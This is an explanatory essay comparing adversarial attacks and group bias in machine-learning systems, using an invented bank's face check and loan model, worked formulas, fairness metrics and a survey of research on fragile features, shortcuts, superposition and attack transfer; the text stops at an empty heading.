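# Do security weaknesses and bias in AI models share a cause? Assessing face recognition, credit scoring and other automated decisions

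## The two failures and the claim that they share a cause

Machine-learning models now make or help make many decisions about people. They compare a face on a phone camera with a passport photograph, estimate whether a loan applicant will repay, and rank job applications before a recruiter opens them. A training procedure derives a model's rules from past examples, instead of programmers writing them. These models can fail in two well-known ways. Small, deliberate changes to an input can cause a wrong decision, and a model can make more errors, or less favourable decisions, for one group than for another. Some security researchers attribute the first failure to the way models learn from data. If they are right, the unequal treatment might have the same cause.

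The running example is an invented bank. It checks customers' identities by comparing a selfie with the photograph on file, and uses a separate model to score their loan applications.

### From data to a decision

The loan model begins as a formula with adjustable numbers. The bank supplies records of past loans, each with facts about the borrower (income, debts, years in the job) and a label, repaid or defaulted. A training algorithm computes the model's prediction for each record, uses a "loss function" to measure how far the predictions are from the labels, adjusts the numbers to reduce this loss, and repeats the process many times. The algorithm doesn't check why a pattern predicts the label. If most of the defaulters in the records happened to apply through one comparison website, using the website lowers the loss just as using income does, and the model will probably use it. The website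 would then be a shortcut feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

In a simple model such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, the features are the columns that the bank supplied. A deep neural network passes the input through many layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Training adjusts all the layers together, and nobody chooses the intermediate numbers. These numbers make up the model's learned representation, the internal features that it builds from its training data and uses to make decisions.

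The last step turns a score into a decision, whatever the features. Suppose the loan model computes income minus twice the debt, both in thousands, and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10 scores exactly 20. The combinations of income and debt that score 20 form a straight line. This line is the decision boundary, the place in the space of inputs or features where the model's decision changes. With thousands of inputs and dozens of layers, the boundary is a folded surface that nobody can draw, but it still separates inputs that get different decisions.

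The bank cannot retrain its face recognition model every time a customer joins, so the network converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) that works like a set of coordinates for the face. Training moves the embeddings of the same person's photographs closer together and those of different people further apart. To check a customer, the system computes the distance between the embeddings of the selfie and the photograph on file, and it reports a match when the distance falls below a threshold $\epsilon$. That threshold fixes the decision boundary. Raising it increases the false match rate (how often the system takes two different people for the same person), while lowering it causes more customers to fail to match their own passports.

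### Attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by when they happen. In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker changes the model's input and leaves the model alone. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the model decides wrongly. The attacker starts from an input $x$ that the model $f$ handles correctly and looks for a change $\delta$, small by some measure of distance, such that $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$. At the bank, an impostor could adjust the pixels of a selfie until its embedding is within $\epsilon$ of the account holder's, while a human clerk would still see the impostor's face.

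For loans, a change to the application counts as evasion only if the resulting decision is *wrong*. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 11 scores 18, and the model refuses the loan. If the applicant pays off 1 from savings, the score rises to 20 and the approval is legitimate. If the applicant instead moves that 1 onto a card that the form does not ask about, the score also rises to 20, but this is evasion because the applicant still owes 11.

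In a poisoning attack, attackers insert or alter training records to put the boundary where they want it. Poisoning can degrade the whole model or change its decisions on a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, the model works normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small square of white pixels. Evasion usually requires much less access, because anyone with the bank's app can submit a selfie, whereas a poisoner has to reach the training data. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and training data, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the answers.

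Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, from their field. Most bias also occurs without an adversary, so it falls outside the field too. The two failures also differ mathematically. An attacker searches for the worst input near a given one, and a single success may be enough, whereas measures of bias are usually averages over many people whom nobody is attacking. A model could in principle show almost no difference between groups and still fail under nearly every attack, or it could resist attacks well and still refuse one group twice as often as another.

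### Bias, in two senses

Bias here means a systematic difference between groups of people in a model's errors or decisions. Statisticians instead call an estimator biased when its average result over many repeated samples differs from the true value. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes this statistical sense but calls it too narrow for the risks that bias in AI poses. The ISO/IEC technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) lists statistical bias among data problems and covers measures of group differences in a separate chapter.

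A model can easily be biased in one sense and not the other. Suppose it overstates default risk by ten percentage points for everyone in group A and understates it by ten for everyone in group B. If the groups are the same size, the average error is zero, but the model still puts group A at a disadvantage. A model that overstates everyone's risk by ten points is biased in the statistician's sense, but its errors are the same for both groups.

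Suppose the bank's loan model decides on 200 applications, 100 from each group. The table also shows who would repay, which a real bank learns only about the people it lends to.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Would repay, and the bank approves | 54 | 35 |
| Would default | 40 | 50 |
| Would default, and the bank approves | 6 | 10 |
| All approvals | 60 | 45 |

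The demographic parity difference is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, regardless of who would repay. Group A's rate is 60/100 and group B's is 45/100, so the difference is 15 percentage points. The equal opportunity difference is the same gap among people who merit a favourable decision, here those who would repay. The rates are 54/60 (90%) for group A and 35/50 (70%) for group B, so the difference is 20 percentage points. For more than two groups, Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source fairness toolkit, defines the demographic parity difference as the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates.

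The equal opportunity criterion comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write $D$ for the bank's decision, $R$ for whether the borrower would repay, and $G$ for the group. Demographic parity requires

$$P(D=\text{approve} \mid G=\text{A}) = P(D=\text{approve} \mid G=\text{B}),$$

and equal opportunity requires

$$P(D=\text{approve} \mid R=\text{yes}, G=\text{A}) = P(D=\text{approve} \mid R=\text{yes}, G=\text{B}).$$

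Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, and the table can illustrate both. The first is that a bank can satisfy it without helping creditworthy people. If the bank approves 15 more people from group B, all of whom will default, both approval rates are 60% and the demographic parity difference is zero. But no more creditworthy people in group B are approved, so the equal opportunity difference is still 20 points. The second is that demographic parity can prevent a bank from using a model that predicts repayment perfectly. If the bank approves exactly the people who would repay, the equal opportunity difference is zero, but the demographic parity difference is 10 points because more people in group A would repay.

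Equal opportunity also has limits, because it ignores how often the bank lends to people who will default and assumes that the record of who merited a loan is correct. According to Fairlearn, such labels may be of little use if the data contain historical biases, and demographic parity may be the better measure when the inputs are known to be biased. Deleting the group column from the data does not solve the problem either, because a model can predict the group from other inputs, which Hardt and colleagues call "redundant encodings".

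Hardt and colleagues also show that no test using only the group, the decision and the true outcome can distinguish between certain mechanisms that produce the same statistics. Both measures use only those three pieces of information. We therefore can't tell from the 20-point gap in the bank's decisions alone whether it comes from a shortcut feature, too few training records for group B or something else. To find the cause, somebody has to look at the features or experiment on the model.

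### What Adversa AI did and did not assert

In June 2021 Adversa AI, a security company in Tel Aviv, announced a black-box attack on face recognition. The company added noise to a photograph of its chief executive, Alex Polyakov, which made the face search engine PimEyes identify him as Elon Musk. In SecurityWeek's article *Becoming Elon Musk*, Adversa's co-founder Eugene Neelou warned that the problem extends to any AI-driven application, including internet platforms, social networks, autonomous cars and voice assistants. He said they all rely on deep learning, "which has fundamental problems in terms of security".

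Neelou was talking about one failure in many systems, and his quoted remarks do not mention unequal treatment. Adversa AI's post *Face Recognition Attack Demo* does mention bias, but as a separate, well-known problem of face recognition, before arguing that attacks need much more attention. It attributes the attacks to "fundamental issues in deep learning algorithms" and does not explain bias. Adversa AI's *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, a survey from two months earlier, also treats the two separately. It lists security and fairness as two of nine characteristics of trustworthy AI, and its count of 1,932 research papers excludes work on fairness unless it concerns attacks or defences. Citing Adversa is therefore not enough to show that the two failures share a cause, because Adversa does not give a cause for bias.

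The company also had a commercial interest in adversarial testing. Its post recommends such testing as the first step towards protection and invites "early adopters" for the company's own technology for testing face recognition. Neelou may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want evidence from people who do not sell the testing. Adversa AI's product range follows the same division as the post. *Continuous AI Red Teaming for Financial Services* lists tests for account-opening fraud, forged identity documents and manipulated collateral decisions, but none for differences between groups.

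As a statement about security alone, Neelou's claim looks half right. Vassilev and colleagues agree that the weakness is fundamental, and note that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that much of modern cryptography relies on. But deep learning can't be the whole explanation. They date the first poisoning attacks to 2006 and 2008, against systems for detecting computer worms and spam, and they cite attacks on linear regression and support vector machines, which are not deep networks. In their account, attacks exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning in general. This matters to the bank because its loan model may well be a logistic regression. It is also unclear how much the attack on PimEyes threatens the bank's face check. Biometric Update's *Black box ploy to fool face biometrics announced by AI security firm* questioned how dangerous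 the attack was, because most identity checks compare one face with one other, whereas PimEyes searches a whole database.

### Four relations that are easy to confuse

"Bias and vulnerability are connected" can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

One cause may produce both failures in a model. Suppose that the bank's face network relied heavily on the contrast between face and background. The network might then make more errors on customers with darker skin in poor light, and an impostor might be able to force a match by altering the contrast. To show that this reliance causes both failures, an assessor has to remove or weaken the feature, keep everything else as constant as possible, and see whether the group difference and the attack's success rate both fall. Finding both failures in the same model is not enough, because they can have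 separate causes.

A shared component may also carry both failures from one system to another. Organisations increasingly build on pre-trained models, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, and if the bank and a competitor license the same face network, both inherit its flaws. The bias and the vulnerability might still be unrelated within that network. The relevant evidence is a record of which systems contain the component, plus measurements of both failures before and after it is replaced. Neelou and Polyakov, in *The History of Adversarial AI*, a set of conference slides, state that attacks are "transferable across applications". Transferability is the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another, so it covers only the attacks. Whether bias also transfers has to be measured separately.

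Or one failure may cause the other. An attacker could add false defaults by members of group B to the bank's records, and the loan model would learn to refuse group B. Conversely, if the face system confuses members of one group with each other more often, an impostor from that group is more likely to be accepted as another member. Evidence for either account has to show which failure caused the other, for instance by inducing one failure in a copy of the model and comparing it with an untouched copy. The right repair also depends on which came first. If poisoned records caused the bias, removing them and retraining would address it, whereas lowering the approval threshold for group B would hide the gap and leave the attacker's records in place.

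Finally, one assessment practice may work for both bias and security weaknesses, whatever their causes. The test of this claim is whether a joint assessment finds problems that two separate ones miss, or finds the same problems with less work. Vassilev and colleagues want developers to evaluate every new defence on several attributes at once, because making a model more robust can make it less accurate or less fair. That reason would hold even if bias and security weaknesses had no common cause.

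## Working out whether one learned feature could cause both

Before testing a real system, an assessor can check whether security weaknesses and bias could share a single cause. A loan model with two inputs is enough to show that they could, and also how easily one can occur without the other.

### A loan score with one bad input

Suppose the bank computes each applicant's score as

$$s = r + 3z$$

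and approves anyone who scores above 0. Here $r$ summarises the applicant's repayment record. To make it obvious which decisions are wrong, assume that everyone with $r$ above 0 would repay and everyone with $r$ below 0 would default. The other input, $z$, is a number that the bank's software derives from the applicant's phone model and email provider. An applicant can change it by borrowing a phone or opening a new email account. It averages +0.25 in group A and −0.25 in group B.

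A typical group A applicant with $r = 0.5$ scores $0.5 + 3(0.25) = 1.25$ and gets the loan. A typical group B applicant with the same $r$ scores $0.5 - 3(0.25) = -0.25$ and doesn't, although both would repay. Typical applicants need an $r$ above −0.75 in group A and above 0.75 in group B. The model therefore turns away creditworthy people in group B and lends to some people in group A who will default.

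If the group B applicant raises $z$ by 0.1, the score becomes $0.5 + 3(-0.15) = 0.05$, and the bank approves. This approval is correct, so strictly speaking it isn't an adversarial example. But the same change also works for people who would default. A typical group A applicant with $r = -0.8$ scores −0.05. Raising $z$ by 0.1 lifts that to 0.25, and the bank approves a loan it will lose money on.

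The weight of 3 on $z$ causes both failures. It turns a difference of 0.5 between the groups' average $z$ into a difference of 1.5 in their scores, and a change of 0.1 in an applicant's $z$ into a change of 0.3 in their score. If the bank sets the weight to 0, both applicants with $r = 0.5$ score 0.5, and borrowing a phone doesn't change anyone's score.

### The same example with any number of inputs

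A linear model with many inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_i$ computes $s = w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a constant. Write $\Delta\mu$ for the list of differences between the two groups' average inputs. The gap between the groups' average scores is then

$$|w \cdot \Delta\mu| = \Big|\sum_i w_i \, \Delta\mu_i\Big|.$$

If $r$ has the same average in both groups, the gap in the example is $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$.

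An attacker who can change every input by up to $\varepsilon$ does best by moving each one the full distance, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The largest possible shift in the score is

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is $0.1 \times (1 + 3) = 0.4$, of which 0.3 comes from $z$.

The sum of absolute weights also limits the group gap:

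$$|w \cdot \Delta\mu| \;\le\; \Big(\sum_i |w_i|\Big) \max_i |\Delta\mu_i|.$$

In the example, the inequality is $1.5 \le 4 \times 0.5 = 2$. Shrinking the weights therefore lowers an upper limit on both failures. Rearranging the inequality gives a result that is more useful to an assessor. The attacker's largest shift is at least $\varepsilon$ times the score gap, divided by the largest difference between the groups on any input. If two groups barely differ on any input and their scores still differ a lot, small changes to the inputs must be able to move the score a lot. If the groups differ widely on some input, the gap is much weaker evidence of this weakness. A weight of 0.5 on an input that differs by 3 between the groups produces the same gap of 1.5, but changing that input by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.05.

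The inequality doesn't hold in reverse. If two inputs each have a weight of 3 and their group differences are +0.5 and −0.5, their contributions cancel out and the score gap is zero, but an attacker can still shift the score by 0.6.

Another limit is that both formulas describe scores, and a shift in a score changes a decision only for people near the boundary. Using one $\varepsilon$ for every input is also unrealistic, because an applicant can borrow a phone more easily than alter a credit bureau's records. In a deep network, slopes that vary from one input to the next take the place of the weights. The slopes at a given photograph predict the effect of a tiny attack on it, but the average faces of two groups differ by much more than a tiny attack would change a photograph, so the inequality doesn't carry over to the bank's face network.

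### Pulling the failures apart

Small changes to the example leave only one of the failures. The table shows scores for typical applicants whose true $r$ is 0.5.

| Version of the model | Group A | Group B | Gap | Effect of raising $z$ by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r + 3z$, with $z$ different in the two groups | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| $r + 3z$, with $z$ averaging 0 in both groups | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.3 |
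| $r$ alone, recorded 0.6 too low for group B | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | none |

When $z$ has the same average in both groups, the bank treats the groups alike, but the vulnerability remains because an applicant with $r = -0.2$ and an average $z$ can still get a loan by raising $z$ by 0.1.

In the last row the bank has dropped $z$, but its records understate group B's repayments, perhaps because a lender that many of them use doesn't report on-time payments. The bank refuses a group B applicant who would repay, and borrowing a phone wouldn't change that. Only the bias remains, and removing it would take better records.

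A learned feature can cause both failures only if the model gives it substantial weight, someone can easily change it, and the groups differ on it. Many features meet only some of these conditions. Postcodes may differ between groups, but if the bank verifies addresses, an applicant would have to move house to change theirs. An applicant can easily change the stated purpose of a loan, but each purpose may be equally common in both groups.

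### Why training would use a fragile feature

If $r$ fully determined who would repay, giving $z$ any weight would not improve the model's predictions. Real repayment records are noisy, so using anything else that predicts repayment lowers the loss. The best-known theory of adversarial examples starts from this observation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks work because models learn patterns that are predictive but easy to disturb.

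They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With the correct answer $y$ coded as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the answer on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each input,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

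A fragile feature (their term is "non-robust") is useful but fails the second condition. Suppose $z$ averages +0.25 among people who repaid and −0.25 among those who defaulted, so its average agreement with the answer is 0.25. Whether $z$ is fragile depends on how far an attacker can move it. A shift of 0.1 reduces the agreement to 0.15, which leaves $z$ useful, but a shift of 0.3 reduces it to −0.05, and $z$ then points to the wrong answer on average.

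Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, and it is equally blind to whether a feature stands in for group membership.

To test the theory, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only fragile features could be useful. They started from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a target class, altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary model assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture that people would call a dog might now be labelled "cat", with only the altered pixels connecting it to cats. They then trained a new model on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

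If the attacks had exploited meaningless quirks of the original model, the new model should have done little better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. It got 63.3% right when the targets were random. A harsher version assigned the targets by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. A model that learned from the visible dog would then get real dogs wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%. A model trained on the original data scored 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger image collection, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets, 64.4% with the fixed rule and 96.6% with the original data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

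I find it hard to see how the new models could score this well unless many attacks use real regularities in the data.

 That supports half of the shared-cause view. The other half needs groups of people, and the CIFAR-10 classes are things like dogs and trucks.

Researchers still disagree about what fragile features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether they are useful in general, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, separate fragile features that are artefacts of a dataset from those that are entangled with robust features. If $z$ is an artefact, the bank loses little by deleting it to repair the model, but if $z$ is entangled, deleting it also removes part of a legitimate signal.

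### Shortcuts cover more, and explain less

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, come closest to stating the shared-cause view. They treat many failures of deep learning as symptoms of networks learning rules that work on standard tests but fail elsewhere. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images that always had stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location instead of shape. When the shapes moved, it fell to random guessing, but testing on more data from the same source would not have exposed the problem because the network did well on new images with the original layout.

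Geirhos and colleagues link shortcut learning to both failures. They write that adversarial examples are "at least partly" a consequence of it because attacks alter highly predictive patterns, which is the same reason Ilyas and colleagues give. They also link "some—but not all" fairness problems to shortcuts. Their example is a hiring tool that Amazon developed using past human decisions as training data. The tool favoured men, and removing applicants' names didn't help because the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. This is quite close to $r + 3z$, since the college name differs between the groups and an applicant can leave it out. However, Geirhos and colleagues discuss the tool only as a case of unfairness.

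A shortcut also needn't be fragile. Their best-known example is a network that recognises cows by the grass behind them, and invisible changes to the pixels can't turn a beach into a meadow. They also count it as a shortcut strategy when a model fits the majority group but has high error rates for everyone else, which involves no particular feature. The term is so broad that calling both failures "shortcut learning" doesn't identify a common cause that the bank could remove.

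In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) get closer to a mechanism by generating data with two hidden features and varying how well each predicted the label and how easily a model could extract it. In one setting, the more predictive feature matched the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, especially deeper networks. Linear models hardly showed the effect. If the bank's loan model is a logistic regression, a weight of 3 probably reflects how well $z$ predicted repayment in the records. The bank's face network, however, might give a large, bright background more weight than its predictive value in the training data justifies.

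### One remedy, or equal effects

In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) argue that if shortcuts cause so many failures, one method might address all of them. To look for traces of shortcuts in a network, their method links neurons whose activations are strongly correlated, then gradually lowers the correlation required for a link and records which loops appear and how long they last. They interpret a long-lasting loop as a possible shortcut path because it suggests that a set of neurons keeps firing together.

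One of their two main case studies uses "unlearnable" images, altered so that models trained on them learn nothing useful. They trained 70 networks on each of six kinds of unlearnable data and 70 on clean data, and the loops differed clearly. The other case study compares ordinary networks with fairness-trained ones on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They report that the method distinguishes affected from unaffected networks in both studies.

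This is evidence that one method can *detect* both kinds of shortcut. Unlearnable images are a form of poisoning, so we can learn little about evasion from the comparison. The poisoned and biased networks are also separate networks with different tasks. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the origins of the two problems as "quite different".

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, makes a more mathematical claim. For a model's prediction $\hat{Y}$, the correct answer $Y$ and an attribute $A$, he measures bias as

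$$\mathcal{B} = I(\hat{Y}; A \mid Y),$$

the amount that $A$ reveals about the prediction once the correct answer is known. The attribute can be a protected group, but it can also be a misleading background in a photograph. His theorem states that if two problems have nearly the same $\mathcal{B}$, and their inputs overlap enough, the model's accuracy on its worst-treated group will be nearly the same in both. From this he derives exchange rates between problems. A misleading correlation of strength $\alpha$ should do as much damage as an imbalance of about $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ to 1 between subgroups when the labels are balanced, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 19 to 1.

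The theorem can't be right as stated. A model that is correct 95% of the time for every group and either answer has $\mathcal{B} = 0$, and so does one that is correct 60% of the time, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 35 points. The theorem needs at least a condition on overall accuracy. The experimental results are also puzzling. Mehta reports a 3.7% difference in worst-group accuracy between CelebA and Adult Income, a dataset for predicting people's earnings. But his results for standard training are 47.2% and 71.2%, 24 points apart.

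Even a corrected theorem would not settle whether one learned feature could cause both security weaknesses and bias. Mehta does not test adversarial attacks, and he leaves individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions, to later work. Equal effects also don't imply a common cause. The two biased versions of the loan model in the table could be adjusted to refuse the same number of creditworthy people, but the bank would still have to fix the weight on $z$ in one and the repayment records in the other.

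### Vulnerability without a group difference

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may have causes other than fragile features. Earlier explanations were the large number of inputs and chance patterns in limited training data. The formula for the attacker's largest shift shows why both are plausible.

If an image model adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by about $\varepsilon$. An attacker who chooses the directions shifts it by $100\varepsilon$. No single pixel matters much, and the groups needn't differ on any of them. The weights needn't reflect a real pattern either, because with limited data, inputs unrelated to the answer pick up small weights by chance. Their effects cancel out on ordinary images but add up under attack. More data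 would shrink these weights. Too little data can also make a model less accurate for a small group, so a shortage of data may cause both failures, but through different mechanisms.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many attacks use features of the data. For each model they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting points. If an altered image also changed the copies' predictions, the attack had probably used a pattern that all of them had learned. If the copies' predictions hardly changed, the attack had used what Crawford and colleagues call an "adversarial bug", a weakness specific to the attacked model.

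The share of successful attacks that barely affected the copies depended on how much the attacker could change each pixel. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, it was about 40% when each pixel could move by at most 3 steps on a scale of 255, but only 0.2% at 8 steps. A separate test used attacks built to avoid affecting the copies. Random flips, crops and colour changes undid these attacks about 86% of the time, while ordinary attacks nearly always survived the same changes.

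Bugs of this kind are unlikely to explain bias. They vary from one training run to the next and usually affect carefully constructed inputs, whereas bias shows up in ordinary applications from a whole group. A common cause remains plausible for the larger attacks, which do use shared features.

### Interference between features

Another theory locates the weakness in how networks store features. A layer with 20 numbers can represent 100 features if it gives each one a direction in the 20-dimensional space and lets the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because only a few features are usually active at once. But when the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

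$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $v_i$ is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising every one of them by 0.2 adds $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the reading, although the target itself hasn't changed.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed, but hesitated to say how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that more superposition generally made attacks on toy networks more effective, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image model, they could test only whether adversarial training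 reduces superposition, and only indirectly, because nobody had a way to adjust superposition in a real network.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated which attack should work best given the overlaps between features, then ran a standard attack algorithm that did not use their prediction. The attacks it found had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the predicted ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They conclude that superposition is a "sufficient (though not necessary)" condition for vulnerability, so the other explanations remain possible.

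Interference could in principle produce bias as well. The overlaps $v_j \cdot v_i$ work like the weights in the loan formula, so if a feature is more active in group B and happens to overlap with "likely to default", group B will get worse scores even though the feature has no real connection to defaulting. But I expect interference to have a much larger effect on attacks.

On ordinary inputs, few features are active and their overlaps partly cancel, but an attacker can choose an input that makes the overlaps all add together. These three papers measure attacks, and none of the results above involves groups of people.

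In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for networks packing unrelated concepts together. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. He attributes much of the apparent mixing of concepts in InceptionV1, an early image model, to its architecture, and reports that with ordinary improvements 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret. According to the summary in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), he also claims that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

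In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron in a language model often fires on unrelated inputs but contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These findings weaken the idea that networks mix concepts arbitrarily within each neuron, but they don't rule out interference. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to a stream of numbers that all the layers share. Even if each neuron has only one function, these vectors can still overlap in direction. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the language model Llama 3 8B has a stream of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 entries, so the directions for those entries can't all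 be perpendicular. A rate of 1% over sampled cases is also only an average, while an attacker looks for the worst case.

If Cammarata is broadly right, the shared-cause view becomes easier to test. An assessor could look for a neuron in the bank's face network that raises the match score, responds differently to the two groups and whose activation changes under attack. They could then switch it off and measure both failures again.

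### Bias without a fragile feature

Some bias comes from the choice of label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that selected American patients for extra care. The software predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The bank would make a similar mistake if its staff passed group B's loans to debt collectors sooner and it trained its model to predict which loans were passed on. The model could still be biased even if it predicted that label perfectly and resisted every attack.

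Small groups cause a different problem. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources of failure on subgroups, including misleading correlations, rare attributes, unequal numbers of examples per class and attributes absent from the training data. Standard training minimises the average loss, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. If group A makes up 95% of the records and group B 5%, a change that cuts group A's error rate by one percentage point lowers the average error rate as long as group B's rises by less than 19 points.

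A last source of group differences is plain arithmetic. Let $p$ be the share of a group who would repay, $t$ the share of those people whom the bank approves, and $v$ the share of approved applicants who repay. The share of defaulters whom the bank approves is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot t.$$

*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses an identity of this form to show that some error rates must differ when groups have different values of $p$. In the bank's figures for 200 applicants, 60% of group A would repay, the bank approves 90% of those who would repay, and 90% of the group's approved applicants repay. The bank therefore approves 15% of group A's defaulters. If the bank improves its treatment of group B until $t$ and $v$ are also 90% there, it approves 10% of group B's defaulters, because only 50% of that group would repay. The equal opportunity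 difference is then zero, but defaulters in group A still have a better chance of a loan than defaulters in group B.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores. Unless groups repay at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly, a credit score cannot match actual repayment rates within each group while also giving the same average score across groups to people who repay and the same average score across groups to people who default. The bank therefore has to decide which condition to give up, however well its model resists attacks.

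## Finding which systems inherit the same weakness

An altered selfie that fools the bank's face check may also fool a competitor's. If it does, the attack has transferred. The selfie can't transfer to the loan model, which doesn't take photographs as input, but somebody may still find a small change to a loan application that wrongly flips the model's decision. The same type of weakness has then recurred in a second system, and an attacker needs a new attack to exploit it. If a selfie fools both face checks because they contain the same network, fixing that network may protect both firms, but it won't protect the loan model.

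### How a transfer attack works

An attacker who can't see inside the target model starts with a substitute, a model for the same task whose internals are visible. The attacker may download one, or train one on inputs labelled with the target's answers. The attacker then computes a small change to an input that makes the substitute decide wrongly, and submits the changed input to the target to see whether its decision changes too.

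Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used this method against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With a logistic regression substitute and only 800 queries to each target, they made the Amazon classifier misclassify 96.19% of the inputs and the Google classifier 88.94%. Their results on handwritten digits varied much more. Decision trees misclassified 47% to 89% of the altered digits, depending on the substitute, while a deep network misclassified 1% to 38%. They also make transfer conditional on both models performing the same task.

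Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain much of this variation with a short calculation. Let $w$ be the target's slopes (how fast its score changes with each input) and $\hat w$ the substitute's. The attacker moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that works best on the substitute. To a first approximation, the target's score shifts by

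$$\varepsilon \, \frac{w \cdot \hat w}{\|\hat w\|} = \varepsilon \, \|w\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of slopes.

Suppose applicants could change both inputs to the loan score $r + 3z$. An attacker who knows the model can raise the score by 0.32 with a change of size 0.1. If the attacker computes the change on a substitute with equal weights on $r$ and $z$, the gain is still 0.28. The gain falls to 0.10 with a substitute that uses only $r$, and to zero with one that scores $3r - z$. Transfer therefore depends on how sensitive the target is and how well the substitute's slopes line up with the target's. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the substitute's loss changes when it is trained on a different sample of data. An attack on a complicated substitute may exploit a quirk that the target lacks, so simpler substitutes typically work better.

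Loan decisions are easier targets in one respect. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), an attack designed to make one model give a particular wrong answer rarely makes another model give that same answer. But a loan model can only approve or refuse, so any attack that changes a refusal produces an approval.

### Measured transfer rates

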